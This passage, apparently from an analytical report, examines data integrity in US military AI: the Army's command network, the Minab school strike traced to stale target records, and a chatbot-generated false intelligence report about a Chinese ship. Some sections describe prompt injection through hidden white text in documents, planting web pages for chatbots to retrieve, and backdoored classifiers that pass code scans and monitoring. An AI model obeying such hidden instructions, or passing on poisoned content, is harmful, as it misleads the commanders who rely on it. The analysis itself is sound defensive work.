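Sharing data also removes an accidental safeguard. When the artillery and the intelligence staff kept separate maps, a false position on one might disagree with the other, and somebody might ask why. Two applications that read the same entry will always agree, so an officer who compares them may wrongly believe he has checked the position. Separate maps had their own faults, since people make mistakes when they copy coordinates from one system to another.

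### Tests in Colorado and California

The Army has examined the network's security several times since the memo, but has published little about the results. *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites an Army evaluation of an exercise in January and February 2026. The evaluators found progress in all four layers but left a review of system vulnerabilities to later events, so that work remained to be done five months after the memo. In May the 4th Infantry Division held an exercise that included cyber and electromagnetic attacks modelled on real threats. The Army's announcement does not give the number of attacks that succeeded or that soldiers noticed.

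In the largest trial, in July 2026, the division used the network in a mock battle at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a system of more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. An Army official told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers can use it, and Rey said that security teams keep scanning the software afterwards. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the network's defences over the previous year and passed its findings to the developers. If these checks work as the officials described, they resolve the problem of unassessed applications raised in the memo.

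During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically cut it off while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it. This is direct evidence that at least some activity on the network was visible, though the account does not include the investigators' findings. If the application was sound, its users lost access to it unnecessarily. In a real battle, they might have needed it, and an enemy who learned what triggers the quarantine could set it off deliberately.

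Soldiers had complained that the first tablet software made them repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders got the suppliers to change this, and soldiers now log in once while other checks run in the background. This trade-off is sensible because people who can't use a secure tablet will find an insecure substitute. But an enemy who captures a tablet after its owner has logged in may get further than before, so limiting each account's access matters more.

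Some soldiers at Fort Irwin kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because, according to Axios, they were still learning to use the tablets. Others temporarily lost access to parts of the system when connections failed. The published accounts of the trial describe how soldiers used the network but hardly mention whether they worried about tampering, so they provide little evidence about trust. The whiteboards would still help against tampering, because an intruder cannot edit them and a position that differs between board and tablet gives the crew a reason to ask questions.

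On 29 July the Army declared the network ready to spread to more units. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Three weeks later, government auditors reported that the Army had neither a detailed schedule for equipping its units nor an estimate of the full cost. They did not assess whether the network was secure.

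The network is now growing quickly, and each new application gives the security staff more code to check. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reports that the Texas-based corps began receiving the transport and infrastructure layers in September. Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, adds that the Army has since hired nine companies to write applications, for $93.6 million in the first year, and is delivering the software to I Corps, which commands forces in the Indo-Pacific. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

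### A breach at the Air Force

The risk that Chiulli described extends beyond one Army prototype. In November 2026, unnamed sources told Reuters that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform (Global News, *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*). Among many other things, Cloud One runs a command system that combines data from air defence radars across North America.

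One source said the intruders had used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud platform from which administrators manage everything else. Two sources said the Air Force discovered the breach during a system upgrade. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they had got or whether they had stolen anything, and the Air Force would not comment. The story does not mention altered data, but an Air Force officer who used a Cloud One application that autumn would have struggled to tell whether its data was sound.

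In response, the Air Force blocked updates to applications already on the platform, so staff could not install fixes for serious flaws that the technology industry had just disclosed. The block protected integrity but somewhat reduced availability, and perhaps security as well.

Access control is also unfinished across the Pentagon. Biometric Update's *Pentagon seeks new identity system* describes a request for proposals of 6 November 2026 from the agency that runs the department's shared networks. The agency acknowledges that its identity system still relies heavily on broad roles and does not automatically detect when one person collects permissions that should be kept separate. A user with such permissions might both enter a record and approve it, and a commander who sees "approved" would wrongly assume that two people had looked at it.

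### Are the vulnerabilities new?

Every flaw in the memo could have appeared in an ordinary IT system, such as one for payroll. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist, similarly argues that adding AI to military systems creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. The consequences differ, because interference can affect an alliance's ability to see, decide and act once its forces depend on these systems. The study draws on interviews, a closed workshop and invented scenarios, so its conclusion is expert judgement rather than measurement.

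The older cases support that judgement. The Predator video needed encryption, and the infected phones needed the same protection as anyone else's. The Army's network needed access limits, logs and code reviews, which were standard practice long before anyone proposed using AI on a battlefield. An army that treats AI security as a new subject may spend its money on defending the model while leaving the target list open to every user.

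The consequences do grow, but AI is only partly responsible. Connecting everything to one store of data would let a false position spread to every screen even if people did all the analysis. AI would make it spread faster. A clerk copying a false position into a report might notice that it lies in a lake, but software can pass it to a gun crew before anyone looks. The Atlantic Council shares RAND's worry that interference is hard to tell from malfunction. It considers people the most vulnerable element because they fall for fraudulent emails and lose skills they hand over to machines.

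The argument is weaker for attacks on the models themselves. The study lists the poisoning of training data among the possible attacks, so it evidently treats poisoning as an old kind of vulnerability in a new place. That is true in a broad sense, because saboteurs have long tampered with what their enemies rely on. Prompt injection also has a precedent in SQL injection. For decades, attackers have typed database commands into web forms, and poorly secured websites have run them.

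It is more useful to check whether old defences still work against an attack than whether the attack resembles earlier ones. Programmers can reliably stop attackers from inserting database commands through a web form by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data as one text, so this defence is not available. Programmers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary code by correcting the faulty lines, but a backdoor in a model is not contained in lines of code that they could correct.

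On the Army's network, an image classifier with a backdoor could pass the code scan because its code contains nothing malicious. The monitoring tools would detect no abnormal behaviour. If the classifier entered a photograph of a tank in the database as a lorry, the log would correctly show that an authorised application had examined the photograph and made the entry.

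## Outdated target data and the Minab school strike

Access limits, logs and encryption protect data from unauthorized people, but a record can also become false without anyone touching it, when the thing it describes changes. That seems to have happened with the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. American missiles hit the school while pupils were in class on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. US target data described the building as part of a naval base.

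Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, puts the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. It reports that after the first hit, the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room and telephoned their parents, and that a second missile then hit that room. The analysis reports three missiles in total, while a Bloomberg investigation, carried in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles.

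Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. Iranian state media gave the highest figure, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) quotes an Iranian ambassador's figure of 150 students. In April the prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156, which *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The US government has not confirmed any figure.

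### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and a Revolutionary Guard navy base in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the watchtowers near the school were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, which summarises a CNN report, describes an image from December 2025 that shows dozens of children playing in the yard. The school also had a website.

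The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, still labeled the building as military. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA passed this label to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, where officers used it to create the target coordinates. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March investigators did not yet know why nobody had caught the error. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

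Jamming made Excalibur shells miss the coordinates their gunners had entered. The missiles at Minab apparently hit the coordinates they were given, so better guidance would not have helped.

### A correction in the wrong database

An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, according to another Bloomberg report, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The analyst recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

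That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering data by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office called it "unable to meet current needs". Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, so the two run side by side and MIDB remains the authoritative source. At least two systems in which analysts record remarks about imagery have historically had no link to MIDB.

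An error can survive in this arrangement even if nobody is especially careless. The analyst who enters a remark may believe he has reported the change, while an officer who opens the official record sees no remark and may believe there was nothing to report. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists, so the school was listed as a target in the same system that should have listed it as protected.

The analyst's tool and the official database disagreed about the building for more than six years, and apparently nobody compared them.

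### Warnings that the data was old

On 7 July 2026 CNN reported, citing three unnamed sources, that senior commanders had approved Iranian targets despite warnings that the intelligence was years out of date. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that the warnings were built into the target-development platform. According to Harici, both MIDB and MARS indicated that the information needed updating before use, and a target needed a senior officer's approval to go on a strike list. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that US officials neither confirmed nor denied the story.

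The reported warnings were about the age of the data, and an old record may still be correct. None of these accounts mentions anyone telling the commanders that the building was a school.

That reasoning becomes dangerous on a long list. For example, if 1% of military buildings change to civilian use each year, the share still in military use after t years is 0.99ᵗ.

| Age of the records | Chance that one record is still right | Changed buildings among 1,000 targets |
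|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 10 |
| 5 years | 95% | 49 |
| 10 years | 90% | 96 |

The true rate is unknown, and most converted buildings would not be schools. But at the assumed rate, an officer who reviewed 1,000 ten-year-old records one at a time would be right to think each one probably correct, and if he approved them all, he would approve strikes on 96 buildings that had changed.

Analysts could not update every record before the war. They began with mobile targets and sites that threatened American forces, and left many fixed buildings for later. This order suits strikes on missile launchers, whose positions go out of date within hours, but it is less suited to sparing civilians, because a launcher that has moved may leave an empty field, while a barracks that has changed use may be full of people. Commanders could also often have postponed striking an unchecked building with little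 military disadvantage, since it would still be there the next day. According to Bloomberg's sources, they did not wait because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. Striking the school building could serve that aim only if Iran's forces still used it, and nobody had checked whether they did.

### An unpublished investigation

The US government has confirmed very little about the cause. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that a general from outside Central Command would investigate, and promised to share the truth "when we have it" (Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). Since then officials have repeated that the investigation continues and that the United States does not target civilians. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the school was on an active Revolutionary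 Guard missile base, according to Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. The images of a fence and separate entrances are evidence against that description. President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. By July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that anyone would ever know, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

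Almost everything else comes from unnamed sources, though some claims are better supported than others. The New York Times, Reuters, Bloomberg and CNN all had sources who blamed outdated data, but some of these may be the same people. Bloomberg and CNN both reported the unconnected tool. The claim that warnings were bypassed rests on CNN's three sources. DIA staff and commanders would each look better if the blame fell on the other group, so it matters who these sources are, and outsiders can't tell.

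The investigating general reportedly submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. Cohen's sources said that leaders had not ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and attributed the delay to failures going back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections, while both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force its release. Officials had not named a cause by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic.

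Outside bodies disagree about whether the strike was a war crime. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that it was, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Just Security considers the strike a breach of the laws of war but doubts that a mistake based on old database entries meets the intent requirement for a war crime. It says commanders' responsibility might be different if someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. A warning that the data was old may not be specific enough.

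### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets staff plan strikes in one program. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the military integrated Claude, Anthropic's language model, into it in late 2024, and commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. The published accounts don't make clear to what extent the software found new targets or sorted ones that people had already listed.

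In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former officers and people familiar with the campaign. They thought the compound had probably come from a list people had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets.

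In Bloomberg's September account in the Los Angeles Times, people involved in the investigation said that the site had gone into Maven with its false classification and come out among the recommended targets for the first day. If they are right, Maven did handle this target. But none of these accounts suggests that Maven or Claude first classified the school as military, so the software could have passed on the error without creating it.

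The same officials said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and, for reasons that are unclear, expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, this was an unusual form of automation bias, in which staff took the lack of an alert as reassurance although nobody has shown that Maven could issue one. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

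The Bloomberg and CNN accounts are hard to reconcile, because staff waiting for Maven to flag old data should have noticed warnings in the databases that fed it. Perhaps the warnings did not carry over into Maven, or senior commanders saw them and the staff did not. The investigation report may explain this. Focus' *Провал розвідки і технологій* reports that one Pentagon official involved in the inquiry said they had been confident in their intelligence and had learned from Minab never to be too confident.

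### Stale data or lost time

The best precedent for the view that stale data alone explains the strike is from the 1999 Kosovo war, when the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin". That mistake happened without AI, and Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI might have prevented the one at Minab because an internet search or a careful comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed the school.

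Others put more weight on speed and volume. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Hundreds of new locations had been added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites The Washington Post. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check in which officials look at new imagery and at disagreements about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a war would be "unthinkable", but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

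The Belgrade case shows that such an error can happen without AI, but Maven may still have made a difference at Minab. Haste cannot be the whole explanation, because the entry stayed wrong through several reviews of the building between 2019 and the war, presumably done under less pressure. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent picture and ask what the building was for.

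The outdated record did no harm until someone put it on a strike list, and CNN reports that commanders then had a warning and set it aside. If that is true, it is hard to argue that stale data alone caused the strike. Maven made an overwhelming first day feasible by cutting hours of work to minutes. The time saved could have gone to checking targets, but the people who ordered that first day chose to use it to strike more of them.

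The commanders' defence is that checking everything takes a very long time. When the US military began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017, the critical information alone took more than a year. Democratic senators point out in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. That was probably too little time to check every target, but commanders could have struck fewer.

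### How an old record can look new

Nobody has reported that an intruder altered the Minab record. It was in the official database and came from the agency responsible for it. Unlike the false AI-written intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the same war, it appears to have been true when it was written. A cryptographic hash would have confirmed that the record had not changed since then, but the record was wrong because it had not been updated. A correction existed, but it was not available where officers needed it.

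Fusion software, which combines data from many sources into one picture, can hide this kind of failure. Suppose one database lists a naval building that an analyst last checked in 2012, and another lists a radar station that a satellite photographed yesterday. To show both on one map, the software reduces each to a name, a category and a position. If it leaves out the dates, the officer sees two identical red symbols. If it stamps each entry with the time of import, the 2012 assessment appears to date from February 2026. If the map's background is a recent satellite image, that also makes the old label look current.

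Copied data can also look like independent confirmation. If three independent sources are each wrong about a building 10% of the time, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If the second and third sources copied the first, the chance is 10%, but the officer sees the same three reports. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in old DIA codes without checking them, it "may have laundered" the error into the strike plan, giving it an appearance of analytical confidence. How Maven displayed the Minab record is not public.

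Showing when each target was last verified would undo much of this. An officer could sort 1,000 targets by age and send the oldest to an analyst first. He would also learn more from the date than from a general warning, which may look the same on a 14-month-old record as on a 13-year-old one. People also soon learn to click past a warning if it appears on hundreds of records.

The date on a target record should show when somebody last confirmed what the building was used for. Staff should not change it merely because they opened the file, copied it or bought a new photograph. If each review of the Minab building had automatically updated this date, the false entry would have looked quite recent.

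Showing when each target was last confirmed as military would not force a commander to wait. One of CNN's sources said, "It was obviously old info," and by that account the people in charge knew enough to stop. But a date would have shown the approving officer that nobody had confirmed this target as military for more than ten years.

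## The AI-written report about a Chinese ship

The Minab record was accurate when it was written, but an intelligence report in the same war was false from the start, and it nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The intelligence report, which had circulated across the US military in the spring, described a Chinese ship in the Middle East carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

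An analyst in the military's special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined this with publicly available information and secret signals intelligence, which comes mainly from intercepted communications, and then misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Shortly before the boarding, officials looked into the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation.

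All of CNN's sources are unnamed, and some details have more support than others. Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency whose article closely follows CNN's text, gives the number of sources for most of these details.

| Detail | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources |
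| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship really carried | Unknown |
| Which chatbot the analyst used | Unknown |

The Pentagon did not answer CNN. It later told The Daily Beast that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). This statement neither confirms nor denies the story. Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* shows that their letter relies on public reports, so it does not independently confirm the story.

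CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official said the internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, so there are many candidates. If the analyst used an ordinary public chatbot, he also breached confidentiality by putting secret intelligence on an outside company's computers.

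### How the claim lost its origin

An analyst can misread an intercepted conversation, and an enemy can stage one for him to overhear, but staging one takes some effort, whereas anybody can publish a web page. When a chatbot merges intercepts and web pages into one paragraph, the reader can't see which source supports which statement, and so can't tell how much weight to give each statement.

Suppose that one in 1,000 ships like this one carries nuclear parts, which makes the odds 1 to 999. An intercept about the cargo is 100 times as likely to turn up if the ship carries such parts as if it doesn't, and a web page about the cargo is 10 times as likely. If the two are independent, their strengths multiply:

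odds = (1/999) × 100 × 10 ≈ 1

| Evidence about the cargo | Chance that the ship carries nuclear parts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Web page alone | 1% |
| Intercept alone | 9% |
| Both | 50% |

An officer who reads that signals intelligence and open sources point to nuclear parts will probably assume that both support the claim about the cargo. But the intercept may have given only the ship's route, and the claim about the cargo may have come from the web page alone. In that case, the chance that the ship is carrying nuclear parts is 1%, and the officer couldn't tell this from the merged paragraph.

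It is unclear whether the analyst knew what had gone into the chatbot's answer. Most accounts state that the chatbot combined the sources, whereas The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it the mixture. If he chose the documents, he could have gone back to them, but if the chatbot searched government files by itself, he may never have seen them.

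The conclusion about the cargo may have had no source. A false statement that a model invents and presents as fact is called a hallucination. Language models write by predicting which words are likely to come next, so an invented sentence can be as fluent and specific as a well-supported one. The published facts don't establish that this happened with the ship report, and the chatbot might instead have misread an ambiguous entry on the manifest or repeated a false web page. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* treats the report as a clear case of hallucination, while the senators more cautiously wrote of a "potential" hallucination.

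If the model did invent the claim, data integrity in the narrow sense was intact when the chatbot answered, because nobody had altered, forged or deleted any data. But once the analyst sent the answer out as intelligence, the military's files contained a statement about a ship's cargo that no sensor, informant or document had supplied. The effect on the files was much the same as if someone had forged a report. Signatures and hashes would not have exposed the invented claim, because the analyst really had sent the report and nobody had changed it since.

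### A standard report from the usual channel

According to Report, the second use of AI produced the kind of standard intelligence report that officials trust. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product.

Officers have had good reason to trust that format. An analyst who writes a standard report by hand has to go through the sources and set out what each one supports, which gives him several chances to notice that something is missing. The finished report is therefore some evidence that a trained person has done the work. A chatbot can produce a report with the same headings in seconds without anyone doing that work. The reader's trust was based on the old way of writing reports, much as the trust of the officer in the decoy example was based on a battlefield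 without decoys.

The report also came through a genuine channel. An American command sent it over the military's own systems, and an officer who gets dozens of reports a day can't investigate each one.

The analyst may well have shown automation bias. Several of CNN's sources said younger analysts tend to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, although none of the accounts gives this analyst's age. Officials also told CNN that the spread of AI puts analysts under pressure to publish faster. But the officers who planned the boarding did not know they were relying on a machine. The Israeli personnel in the targeting experiment approved fewer strikes on a machine's advice than on a human officer's, but commanders can't apply that caution to a report that appears to be a colleague's work.

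### The check that stopped the boarding

The officials who stopped the operation checked how the analyst had produced the report and found that the claim about the cargo did not hold up. They did not need to inspect the ship to discover this.

The reason they looked is not public. If somebody always examines the intelligence behind an armed boarding, the safeguard worked, though late. If they looked only because one officer happened to be suspicious, a similar report could get through next time. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety rules, with no single standard for verifying their output. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) cites one of those sources as saying that such hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. None of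 the accounts explains how anyone discovered those other cases.

A false alarm in 1979 had a similar cause and ended the same way. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts how a recorded missile-attack exercise went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of North American air defence. The recording was intact but no longer labelled as an exercise. Fighters took off, but built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes and the aircraft turned back.

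Checking the report about the ship was also unusually easy, because a cargo ship is slow and an hour's delay would have mattered little to the Americans. Officers with a list of 1,000 targets for one day do not have an hour to check each one. People also had a reason to examine the ship report, because acting on it meant a dramatic response. If the chatbot had wrongly described nuclear parts as farm machinery, no aircraft would have taken off and probably nobody would have checked.

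The remark that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgement, and the boarding might have led only to a Chinese protest. It can also be reasonable to inspect a ship on uncertain evidence, since the inspection shows what is on board. But an armed boarding of a ship from a nuclear power requires stronger evidence than sending a drone for a second look, and the commanders believed their evidence was much stronger than it was.

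### Planting material for a chatbot to find

Nobody has reported that an attacker was involved. But an enemy who wanted the United States to board a Chinese ship could have tried to produce the same report deliberately by publishing false material about its cargo where a chatbot would find it. The material would only have to be online when the analyst used the chatbot, whereas someone who corrupts training data has to wait years for a new model.

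This attack works best on obscure subjects. So little is written about a particular cargo ship that a planted page might be most of what the chatbot finds, whereas a false page about a famous aircraft carrier would be one among thousands. The attacker still has to guess which ship an analyst will ask about, and a well-designed model may ignore a page that no other source supports.

*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops also learn to feed junk or poisoned data into an opponent's AI, and that their leaders drill their own teams to notice when their machines are wrong. The Iran war produced plenty of false material even without any special effort to deceive chatbots. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* describes social media filling with fake footage of strikes on American warships and with satellite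 images that purported to show damage.

The best-known attempt to plant material for AI models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov summarises a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that describes the network's coordinated effort to make models reproduce Russian propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. These citations show that the material reaches the chatbots' answers, but not that the effort worked, because a chatbot can cite a page to refute it.

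NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, provides somewhat better evidence on belief. In June 2025 it tested 11 chatbots on false claims then circulating online and got 330 responses.

| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated false information | 94 | 28% |
| Gave no answer | 38 | 12% |
| Refuted the claim | 198 | 60% |

NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated falsehoods 28% of the time. Its reported failure rate of 40% also counts refusals, which don't deceive an analyst. Chatbots would do better on ordinary questions, because NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods it had picked out. Models have also improved a good deal since mid-2025. The chatbots most often repeated the false claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. Less than a year later, during another war with Iran, an analyst's chatbot produced a false claim about a Chinese ship.

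Planted material gains credibility it lacks on the open internet when it enters a system that also holds classified information. A false public web page by an unknown author may become a sentence in a classified report, and the reader will assume that American intelligence vouches for it.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Unlike planted falsehoods, which give a model false information about the world, prompt injection changes what the model does. A shipping document could contain an instruction for the chatbot to describe the cargo as nuclear parts, written in white or tiny letters that the analyst would not notice.

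In November 2025 Air Force Times reported warnings from current and former officers that adversaries were likely to use this method to steal files or distort decisions. Liav Caspi, who served in an Israeli cyberwarfare unit and co-founded a security company, compared a chatbot under such influence to "a spy in your ranks". The known cases were demonstrations on civilian products. One researcher hid commands in a document about horses, and OpenAI's browser returned "Trust No AI" when a user asked it to analyse the document. Another found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that might have let attackers steal emails. Microsoft replied that its staff constantly try to hack Copilot to find such flaws. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

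Newer models may resist hidden instructions much better than those of 2025. But even a high rate of resistance would protect an army less than it seems to, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model followed one hidden instruction in 100, an attacker who planted 100 different ones could expect one to work.

Caspi therefore advises organisations to restrict which data an assistant can reach, to limit the damage. The US Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users decide which Army data a commercial model may use and keeps that data apart from outside sources. Caspi compared someone attacking an organisation that has such a tool to an insider who is locked in one room and can't carry anything out. Andre Slonopas of the Virginia Army National Guard, who uses Ask Sage, is confident in the Army's defences. Ask Sage's founder says the company has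 stopped every attack on it, but the founder has a commercial interest in saying so, and the company can count only the attacks it noticed.

A locked room protects secrets well, but it would have done little to prevent the harm from the ship report, because that harm came from the chatbot's answer, which the analyst himself passed on. Restricting the chatbot to trusted documents would help more, but then it could not read the open internet.

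### Keeping secret and open sources apart

That is a considerable loss when the subject is a cargo ship, because much of what an analyst needs to know about its owner, route and port calls is in commercial records and the position signals that ships broadcast.

Foreign users show how much such data can reveal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that MizarVision, a Chinese company, claims on its website to have located American weapons in the Middle East before the war and exposed how carrier groups refuel. These claims are advertising, and the company does not disclose its data sources. Schuler also cites Anthropic's finding that someone linked to Iran was using its Claude models to build software that tracks American naval positions from public information.

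An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2024) argues that intelligence agencies still overrate secret information, a habit from the Cold War, when there was little good public information to compare it with. The Minab strike supports this argument, because the secret record was wrong and the school had a website.

A chatbot can also read in minutes what would take an analyst days, and a ship may have reached port before the analyst finishes.

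The main argument against mixing is that it gives outsiders a way to corrupt the data. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) says that such a system becomes both more useful and more exposed as it holds more data, and that AI can now produce forged documents and synthetic images to corrupt that data. It cites the Chinese ship as an example of the risk. The example is imperfect because nobody has shown that the open-source half of the data caused the error. The paper also says the parts were supposedly going to Iran, whereas CNN's report gave no destination, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

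Neither argument requires combining the sources in one paragraph. Minab calls for a system that compares secret and open data, which works only while the two can still be told apart. An analyst who reads both on one screen can notice where they disagree, but a chatbot that blends them into a single account may remove the disagreement.

### A source label on every claim

Software could preserve the distinction by attaching a label to each claim that gives its source and date. An invented report on a ship might then look like this:

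| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The ship left port on 3 April | Ship's position signal, 3 April |
| It carries industrial pumps | Manifest, 2 April |
| The buyer works for a nuclear programme | One website, author unknown |
| The pumps are parts for nuclear weapons | Model's inference, no source |

Labels would show an officer that the alarming claim is the one without a source before he sent any aircraft. They would also let him discount one kind of evidence without throwing out the whole report. In the earlier calculation, an officer who learned that the web page was a plant could lower his estimate from 50% to 9%. If a source later proved false, staff could find every report that depended on it.

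Labels also help when one report is based on another. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises an event from an exercise, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. If each claim kept its label, the officer would see that all three documents come from the same invented event.

The software that retrieves the documents has to attach the labels, because a chatbot writing them can invent a source just as it can invent a cargo. People also have to leave the labels in place, and an analyst who asks AI to shorten and clarify a report may lose them without noticing.

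A single label on the whole document, such as "produced with AI", would be less useful. It would have warned the officers in the spring of 2026. But Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy is to give AI models to all three million of its staff. If the staff use these models, nearly every report will soon carry the label, and officers will learn to ignore it.

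A correctly labeled claim can still be false, since the crew may have faked the position signal. Labels also cannot show that a claim is missing. If a smuggler's hidden instruction made the chatbot leave out his cargo, every claim still in the report could have a genuine source.

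## Rules and technical checks for military AI data

An enemy who can edit a report can also edit its source labels, so the labels need as much protection as the report's claims. Cryptography provides most of the tools for this. US law now requires the Pentagon to protect its AI systems against tampering, while the Pentagon's own January 2026 strategy requires it to field them faster.

### Encryption without integrity

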